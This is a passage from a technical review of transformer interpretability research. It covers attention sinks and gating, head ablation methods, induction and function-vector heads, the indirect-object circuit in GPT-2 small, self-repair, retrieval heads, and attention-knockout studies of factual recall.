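The fourth token in that example behaves like an attention sink, a token that receives much attention while contributing little content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in Llama 3.1 405B about 80% of heads had a strong sink at the first token, meaning that they gave it an average weight of at least 0.3. Sinks are useful because softmax has no setting for "read nothing". A head can approximate one as follows:

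1. The weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put them somewhere even when the text contains nothing it is looking for.
2. Every position can read from the first token. The first token can read only from itself, so the rest of the text never affects its vector, and the model can use it as a fixed reference point.
3. The head gives the first token a high score by default, but gives a still higher score to the thing it is looking for.
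4. The first token's value is short. When nothing beats the default, the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head works like an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text. Of the value vectors they plot, the apostrophe's is the longest and the marker's is the shortest. Luger and colleagues note that their tool examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it would miss a rule that depends on competition between several keys, as this one seems to.

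*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need attention sinks for some tasks. In one such task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens' vectors when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If it put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, the value matrix would have to shrink those tokens to almost nothing. But the same matrix applies at the trigger, where the model needs their content to compute the average. The model must therefore put nearly all the weight on the start marker wherever the output should be zero.

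For one attention layer, this holds at every non-trigger position with high probability if the error is small enough. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one position. The networks contain only attention, so the result does not carry over directly to a full language model. Ran-Milo also constructs a solution with no sink by replacing softmax attention with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1.

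Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also slow the collapse described in the previous section, because a head that reads from the sink does not mix the other tokens. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through the layers. It spread much more widely when they removed the start marker. However, Gemma relies on that marker, so removing it may disturb the model in other ways.

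### What produces a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how Llama and Qwen models make the first token easy for attention heads to find. An early MLP layer writes enormous values into a few coordinates of that token's residual stream, which remain until a late layer cancels them. Normalisation before each attention layer scales the vector back to an ordinary length, but these coordinates still dominate it, so the vector is almost the same whatever the first token is. Its key is therefore nearly constant too, and many heads have learned queries that match it. In the seven models they checked, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced these huge values when placed first.

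*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes from a similar analysis that sinks are a consequence of these values and not of softmax. Sun and colleagues' training experiments count against the stronger claim that sinks require huge values. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads with a sink. Adding a normalisation step after each layer cut the largest values from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Many current models thus seem to produce sinks through huge values, although a model can produce them another way.

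This matters for the coordination claim because in these Llama models an MLP layer writes the values that lead many later heads to attend to the first token. But when Sun and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with more attention layers, the sink ratio rose to 73.9%, so MLP layers evidently aren't needed for sinks either.

If a sink serves as an off switch for a head, giving the head a separate off switch should reduce the attention on the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the vector at the current position. In their 15-billion-parameter models, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates averaged 0.116, so they mostly reduced the heads' outputs.

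How much a gate reduces the sink depends on its design. When all heads shared one set of gate values, 30.1% of the weight still went to the first token, and with gates that ignored the input the figure was 36.4%. It was 45.1% when the gates were restricted to values between 0.5 and 1, so that they could no longer shut anything off. Sun and colleagues' models behaved in much the same way. Gates that depended on the current vector, with a separate gate for each head, brought the sink ratio down to 6.4%, compared with 41.3% for gates that did not depend on the input. The sink apparently allows each head to read from other tokens on some inputs and not on others. This is a form of selection, even though in a plot the head looks stuck on one meaningless token.

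A sink can also be exactly equivalent to a gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator has the same effect as multiplying all the weights by a sigmoid gate. If Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores and eᵇ is the constant, every weight is multiplied by Z/(Z + eᵇ). A sink token with a value of zero has the same effect. In the worked example, Z was 11.107 and the sink added 100, which gives a factor of 0.1. Qiu and colleagues' gate is more flexible because it can use information that the attention scores don't contain.

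Researchers still disagree about why models use sinks as much as they do. Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts and report finding them. Sun and colleagues found that the maximum training length made little difference in their models, with sink ratios of 42.1% at 256 tokens and 46.0% at 4,096. Practice on short contexts did matter. When they computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the ratio fell to 13.0% without worsening perplexity. They suggest that sinks let a head concentrate on nearby words by absorbing weight that would otherwise go to distant ones.

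Sinks are also not always empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that process images and text in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence for gating as a way to remove sinks stops at 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and their ungated model scored 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before they extended the models beyond their training length, the two scored almost the same.

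### From a pattern to an effect

A very small attention weight is often better evidence than a large one. If a head gives a position almost no weight, it copies almost nothing from there unless the value vector is unusually long. A head can give a position a large weight and still copy little, because the value vector there may be close to zero. But a small weight only shows that this head did not read much directly from that position. The content may have moved to another position first, as the Zambian charity's name did.

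Patterns are therefore most useful for forming hypotheses about what a head responds to. We can test these hypotheses by changing the text, as Luger and colleagues did when they found the limit at 1986 and the effect of replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". These tests show where a head attends, but ablation and patching are needed to test whether the model's answer depends on that attention.

A negative result from such an experiment can also mislead. Kadem and Zheng give the example of two components that do the same job, where removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect.

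## Experiments that remove attention heads

If a model depends on an attention head, removing the head should make the model worse at something. In a head ablation, researchers run a trained model on a set of prompts and overwrite the output of one or more heads before it enters the residual stream. The later layers run as usual, and the researchers compare the answers with those of the intact model. How much the answers change depends partly on what the researchers substitute for the head's output.

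### What to put in the head's place

Suppose a head writes two numbers into the stream whenever a person's name should come next. The first is always 5, and later layers use it as a sign that a name is due. The second is 1 if the name is Mary and −1 if it is John. On a prompt whose answer is Mary, the head writes (5, 1).

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with (0, 0). This removes both the information about Mary and the constant 5, so the model may fail only because later layers have lost a value they normally receive. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts. If half of the prompts are about John and half about Mary, the average is (5, 0), which removes only the part that varies between prompts. Resample ablation uses the head's output from another prompt, such as (5, −1). The head does produce this value, but it pushes the model towards the wrong name, so it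 can do more damage than a missing head would.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and replaced head outputs with averages instead. Their task used sentences in which one of two names appears twice. An average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over similar sentences containing three different names.

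All three methods remove both a head's selection of where to read and the content it copies. This is a drawback for testing the selection claim, because a model might need some content from the text without needing the head to select it. Replacing only the head's queries is a more direct test, because the head still copies from the text but can no longer adjust where it reads to suit the question.

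### Comparing with random heads

Removing any 50 heads may harm a model, so researchers repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen heads as a control. The random heads should come from the same layers, since some layers matter more than others. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), for example, if three of the removed induction heads are in layer 24, the control removes three random heads from layer 24.

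Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, adds a second comparison, which removes every head in the layers being studied. If removing a handful of heads does nearly as much damage as removing all of them, those few account for most of what the layers contribute. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four heads in its first layer cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. Xu trained the model six times from different random starting points, and each version used different heads for the task.

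### Induction heads and learning from context

In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, are responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations on the smaller ones.

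Part of their evidence is that induction heads form during the same short period early in training when over 75% of the final in-context learning appears. Predictions also change during this period as induction would suggest. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

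Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, and normally an earlier head has to supply it. They let each head mix every key with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models, which normally show no sudden improvement in in-context learning, now showed one, and in deeper models it came earlier.

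"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used ablations to get its most direct evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. In small models without MLP layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The paper describes the result as only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers. It reports no ablations for its largest models and describes the evidence there as correlational.

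Later work tested larger models and a different measure. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and then a new question, which is what most researchers mean by in-context learning. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find these, they

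1. averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word;
2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was;
3. inserted one head's average output and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Some heads scored highly on both tests, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Olsson and colleagues had used the same name for a different ability, and on their measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in most of the models.

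The comparison of accuracy somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on tasks of this kind but chose induction heads by their attention patterns on random tokens. Using separate tasks to choose and test the heads reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Induction heads may also matter during training in ways that ablating heads in a finished model cannot reveal. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes "symbolic induction heads", which attend mainly to the last item of each example, and suggests that their output can be thought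 of as a function vector.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) found the same split in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class: a standard transformer, a looped one, and one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training. Removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the improvement in loss over the text.

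When they removed a larger share of the heads, however, the looped and grown models depended more on induction heads than the standard one did. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing later in the text. In the looped and grown models, losing induction heads eventually did more damage than losing function-vector heads. How much a model relies on either kind of head therefore depends on its architecture and training, as well as on the task.

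### Finding the indirect object

The standard example of heads working in sequence comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 3.56.

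They traced the mechanism backwards from the answer by a method they called path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, but only along chosen routes, such as the route to the final logits or to the queries of one later head. If the preference for "Mary" falls, the head was passing on something useful by that route. They found a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform the task, made up of 26 heads in seven groups. Its main steps are:

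1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the final "to", four heads in the eighth and ninth layers attend to the second "John" and copy this information across. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".
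3. Name-mover heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, also working at "to", use the information in their queries. It lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The early heads mostly pass on a position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the preference for "Mary" fell almost as much as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads here therefore indicate where a word occurred, instead of predicting the word that followed it as their name would suggest.

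If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when "Mary" is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part where John gives something away. The model preferred "John" in 23.4% of these cases, compared with 0.7% for the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%.

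Here one group of heads changes where another group attends, and the model's answer depends on that change. This is better evidence for coordination than showing that a head copies something useful, although it concerns one narrow task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit still produced 87% of the original logit difference, but they left all the MLP layers running. Removing all the MLP layers made the model unable to do the task, although removing any one after the first did little harm.

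### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads now moved the right name to the output, which most of them had not done before. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one attention layer, another compensates, even in language models trained without dropout. Some researchers had suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups. The paper also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of the model's most likely next token. If they lower it less after an ablation, that would also hide part of the damage.

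Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the output with the effect of removing the head. Suppose a head's own output adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but replacing that output with one from another prompt lowers the logit by only 0.5. Changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this method to every head in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

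Some compensation happens without backup heads. Olsson and colleagues point out that the normalisation step before the logits can hide the importance of heads that do similar things. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of the right answer, and everything else in the residual stream adds 4 at right angles to it. The vector has length √(6² + 4²) = 7.21, so after scaling to length 1, the part that favours the answer is 6/7.21 = 0.83. Removing one head halves the unscaled part from 6 to 3, but it also shortens the vector to 5, so the scaled part falls by only 28%, to 3/5 = 0.60.

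A small drop in performance after removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little. Removing a whole group helps only if the group includes the backups, which may be hard to find in advance. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the full model. The two behaved alike when the groups were chosen at random or by function, but a search for the worst cases found groups whose removal left a gap in logit difference of up to 3.09 between them, or 87% of the original. The full model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit didn't include.

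### Heads that retrieve what the text implies

Self-repair did not preserve the models' performance in a July 2026 study of retrieval, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, by Gema, Alex and Minervini. The study used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant statement in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that shares few or no words with it. For instance, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question might ask who has been to Helsinki.

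Earlier methods for finding retrieval heads looked for heads that attend to a token just as the model produces it. That misses a head that reads "Kiasma" and raises the logit of "Yuki". Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) measures what the head writes. The contribution of position j is

φⱼ = αⱼ (u · W_O vⱼ)

where αⱼ is the attention weight, W_O vⱼ is what the head would write from that position, and u is the vector that turns the stream into a logit for the answer. A weight of 0.30 contributes nothing if the written vector is at right angles to u, while a weight of 0.08 can contribute a lot.

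The relevant statement is then compared with the rest of the text. In the paper's worked example, the statement has 12 tokens, which contribute 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. The difference, 4.47, is the head's score on that prompt, and its final score is an average over many prompts.

After ranking the heads, Gema and colleagues removed the highest-scoring ones and tested the models on 800 new prompts. They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on how much of the correct answer appears in the output in the right order. The results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, were:

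| Heads removed from Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 with the highest LOCOS scores | 0.000 |
| 50 ranked by the same comparison, but using attention weights alone | 0.148 |
| 50 ranked by literal copying | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the answer, so removing them would lower that logit even if the heads had nothing to do with retrieval. As a control for this effect, Gema and colleagues also removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores. These heads also contribute strongly to the answer, but mainly from irrelevant parts of the text, and removing them left performance near its original level.

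The damage was also specific to retrieval. Without the top LOCOS heads, the models could still name the country a city belongs to, answer popular trivia questions and do simple sums about as well as before. But the example questions are one sentence long, so these tests may not show whether the models could still recall facts after thousands of tokens of other text. In five of the six models, retrieval of literally stated answers also got worse, though less than performance on NoLiMa did.

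Two other long-text benchmarks gave similar results for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking an object's location through a story. Across six models and both benchmarks, removing random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in 11 of 12 cases.

The choice of heads was less reliable outside the Qwen3 family. All six models did very badly on NoLiMa after losing 50 LOCOS heads, and five scored near zero, but on MuSiQue the literal-copying heads mattered more than the LOCOS heads in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models. Ranking heads by activation patching also gave a different list. Its top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore claim that the 50 heads matter as a group, but not that each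 one is important.

This is a particularly good test of the selection claim because of how they removed the heads. They replaced each head's queries with one average query, computed from 50 prompts, and left its values and output matrix unchanged. (An appendix describes setting the queries to zero, which would spread the attention evenly.) The heads could still move content between positions but could no longer select it according to the question. For these tasks, the models needed to select content as well as move it.

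### Whether circuits stay small in larger models

A circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small might become a circuit of thousands in a model with many more heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. The comparison is between Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, and Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. Sharing reduces the memory a model needs when generating text. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, always choosing the most damaging, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

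| Model | Indirect object | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts don't rise steadily with size in either family, and they are much lower for Qwen2.5. (The paper's text gives a count of eight for fact recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but its table gives one.) But the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only a comparison of matched models could separate these causes.

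There are other reasons for caution. Venkatesh notes that disabling one shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B seven heads share each set, so a count of one may involve several heads. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive heads for recalling facts are in the first layer. A head there could do something basic that all later processing needs, so removing it might spoil almost any task. The control for the indirect-object task doesn't settle this, because it removed a random head from a middle layer. The Pythia models also did not do that task well. In Pythia-1.4B the right name's logit was only 0.41 higher than the wrong one's, which makes the right name about 1.5 times as likely, compared with about 35 times in GPT-2 small.

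The size of a circuit also depends on the measure. In every model tested, Xu found a group of three to six heads necessary for induction. Removing three heads from Pythia-1B did 94% as much damage as removing a larger group, whereas Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads from Pythia-1.4B. The intact Pythia-1B scored only about 4% on Xu's test, so a small disturbance could bring it close to zero. Venkatesh measured the model's loss, which can keep getting worse long after the model stops giving the right answer.

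A small circuit may also do more than the benchmark tests. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads specific to hazardous knowledge. In smaller models, removing a single head could reduce scores on both a hazardous-knowledge test and a general-knowledge test to near chance, while leaving ordinary language intact. The head seemed to handle multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. Llama 3.1 8B showed some signs of heads specific to the hazardous topics, but removing them did little damage.

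The LOCOS results are better evidence that some circuits stay concentrated, because they include three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and compare the chosen heads with random ones. However, they cover only one kind of task, and outside researchers cannot run this sort of experiment on the largest commercial models.

### Necessary for a task, or in charge of it

Together, these ablations are strong evidence that some tasks require selection by particular groups of heads. Supporting the coordination claim also requires comparing heads with other components, which removing heads doesn't do. In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task also fails without the later MLP layers, so those layers would count as organising the computation too if being necessary were enough.

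The retrieval heads also have a limited role. The model can still perform recall and arithmetic without them, so these heads don't direct its processing in general. Other heads might, but an ablation that ruined every task would be hard to interpret, because removing any widely used component could have the same result.

The S-inhibition heads remain the best evidence for coordination, since their output changes which tokens later heads attend to. But Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They intervened only on attention heads, so they could not tell how much the MLP layers contributed to the queries and keys that produce that pattern.

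## Experiments that block attention between chosen tokens

Researchers can leave a model's attention heads in place and stop them from carrying content from one chosen position to another, over a chosen range of layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It can show which tokens the heads have to read from and in which layers the content has to move. Removing a head shows only that the model needs it, because the head can then no longer carry content between any two tokens.

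### How a knockout works

A knockout works like the causal mask, but blocks attention only between the chosen pair of positions, in every head of the layer. All other positions in that layer attend as before.

The reading position's weights must still add up to 1, so blocking one token raises the weights on the others. In the worked example from the first section, a head gave three tokens weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its output was (0.755, 0.335). If we block the first token, the other two weights rise to 0.731 and 0.269, and the output becomes (0.269, 1.000). Blocking removes the first token's content, but it also makes the head copy about three times as much from the other two.

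This side effect is worst when the blocked token is an attention sink. A head that had been adding almost nothing to the stream may then add a lot. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, found that removing attention to the start marker severely reduced performance, even though the marker contains no information about the sum.

Information can also get around a knockout. If we block a route in layer 20, the content may already have crossed in layer 10, or it may travel through a third token. Researchers therefore block a window of several neighbouring layers at once. A wider window lets less information get past but shows less precisely in which layers the information moves. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which blocks five layers at a time, warns that the effect depends on the prompt and the window.

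Recent designs add controls for these problems. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies how a model chooses among named options by blocking attention in windows of four layers. One test blocks attention from an option's marker to that option's description, and another blocks attention from the marker to the other options. Comparing these routes in the same layers helps distinguish the loss of particular content from general disruption. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) restricts the knockout to a few heads suspected of linking a cultural item to its associated identity. One control blocks the route for an unrelated identity, and another blocks the original route in random heads from the same layers.

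### Looking up a fact

The best-known use of knockouts is in research on how models recall facts. It built on an earlier method, causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and store its internal values.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
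3. Repeat the noisy run with some of the stored values put back, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

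Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, so those layers must normally help by supplying input to later MLP layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead made no comparable difference. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve the subject's properties at its last token, and attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

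They also made the model give new answers by rewriting the weights of a single MLP layer. This is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it might seem. As Geva and colleagues point out, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that editing weights outside the location that tracing identifies can also change a fact.

Causal tracing finds places where restoring a value is enough to recover the answer, but it doesn't show when the information has to leave the subject. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockouts in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it had predicted correctly. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they blocked attention from the last position to either the subject or the other words, which express the relation. They did this across windows of nine layers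 in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers whether the relation came before or after the subject in the sentence. The 60% may be somewhat inflated, because in prompts like this one the subject includes the first token of the text, which many heads use as an attention sink.

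Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for the whole vocabulary to see what information the model had built up there. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, which approached 50% in the upper layers. When they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position to zero, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

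At the last position, the balance between attention and MLP layers was reversed. In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer, converted in the same way, had the model's answer as its top token for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject cut the figure for attention layers to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation cut it to 31.5%.

In these cases, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject, so the heads did more than pass on whatever was most prominent there. The heads also depended on the earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

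Recall in these models therefore seems to have three stages. MLP layers enrich the subject, attention brings the relation to the last position, and attention then extracts the matching attribute from the subject. But the attention heads also contain some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the value and output weights of at least one head already linked the subject to the answer. These figures rely on reading vectors as lists of words, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation, especially in early layers.

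### Newer models and the role of early attention

The models in both studies, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), are now old. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated versions of the experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers at the subject's last token were again the most important. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers at that token also had a large effect in causal tracing.

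Two follow-up tests gave conflicting answers. In the first, Choe and colleagues restored the stream at the subject but held one layer's output at its noisy value. They did this for the attention layer and the MLP layer where the tracing effect was most concentrated, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

| Model | Attention layer held at noisy value | MLP layer held at noisy value |
|---|---|---|
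| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention hardly matters in the Qwen-based models. In the second test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token to zero, and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were plausible attributes of the subject. Early attention layers mattered a great deal in the Qwen-based models on this test. The researchers trust this result more, because information can still flow through another route when only one attention layer is disturbed. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

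This argument infers where a fact is stored from the damage caused by removing attention, but another explanation fits the same results. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". Until attention has brought information from the other pieces to the last token, the MLP layers there can only use "le". Removing early attention would then prevent recall regardless of where the model stored the fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) suggested this explanation for GPT-J. Tracing also found a strong effect from the earliest attention layers in that model, but a test with frozen outputs suggested that attention was not an important part of the recall itself. Single-token subjects would help to separate the two explanations, since they have no pieces to combine.

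The results also don't divide neatly by model family. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the second test much as the Qwen models did, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

Theoretical work shows that a transformer could divide the task in several ways. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a network in which attention averages the tokens uniformly and an MLP layer picks out the right attribute. It also describes a network with no MLP layer, in which each relation has its own head that reads the subject only when that relation appears in the prompt. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a single attention layer recalls facts with separate heads for the subject and the relation. GPT-2's way of dividing the task is therefore a product of its training, and other models may have learned a different one.

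Recent summaries keep the broad picture and add to it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still describes heads as moving information between positions, and MLP layers as combining features and recalling facts. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), later research found that several mechanisms contribute additively to the answer, and that a small set of heads carries information about the task to the position where recall happens. *All for One* reports a related pattern in mental arithmetic, which the models solve at the last token using information transferred from the other tokens.

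### Label words as collection points

Information can also gather at tokens other than the subject of a sentence. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that contain a few labelled examples, such as film reviews followed by "Positive" or "Negative", then a new review to classify. They hypothesised that each label word collects information about its example in early layers, and that the last position reads from the label words in later layers.

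The researchers used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four tasks: classifying sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions. To test the collecting stage, they blocked attention from the label words to all earlier text. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the models' outputs substantially. Blocking it in the last five layers made hardly any difference, and neither did isolating random words that weren't labels. The necessary information had apparently already reached the label words by the final layers.

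The evidence for the reading stage is mostly correlational. In later layers, attention from the last position to each label word predicted the model's choice with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that the attention caused the choice, because both could result from something already in the residual stream.

Two applications in the same paper make a causal role more likely. Wang and colleagues trained a small set of multipliers for the attention on label words and left the rest of the model unchanged, which raised average accuracy by 16.7%. They also replaced the full examples with stored vectors for the label words, which made the model run 1.8 times as fast. Performance fell only slightly, so these vectors must have contained most of the information the model used from the examples. But both models are old, and the tasks had short prompts with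 a fixed set of answers.

### Tracing routes without blocking them

Knockouts require a researcher to choose the tokens and layers in advance and to run the model again for every choice. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces the routes behind a prediction from a single run. The algorithm works backwards from the final vector at the last position. It keeps the inputs to that vector whose importance exceeds a threshold, then does the same for each input it kept.

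Every vector in the residual stream is a sum of other vectors, and the method treats an input as important if it is close to that sum. For an input z and a sum y, the closeness is

max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Dividing by the total for all inputs gives each one's share. Suppose two heads write (2, 3) and (−1, 3), which add up to (1, 6). The sum has length 7, and the heads' vectors lie at distances of 4 and 5 from it. Their closeness scores are therefore 3 and 2, and their shares are 60% and 40%.

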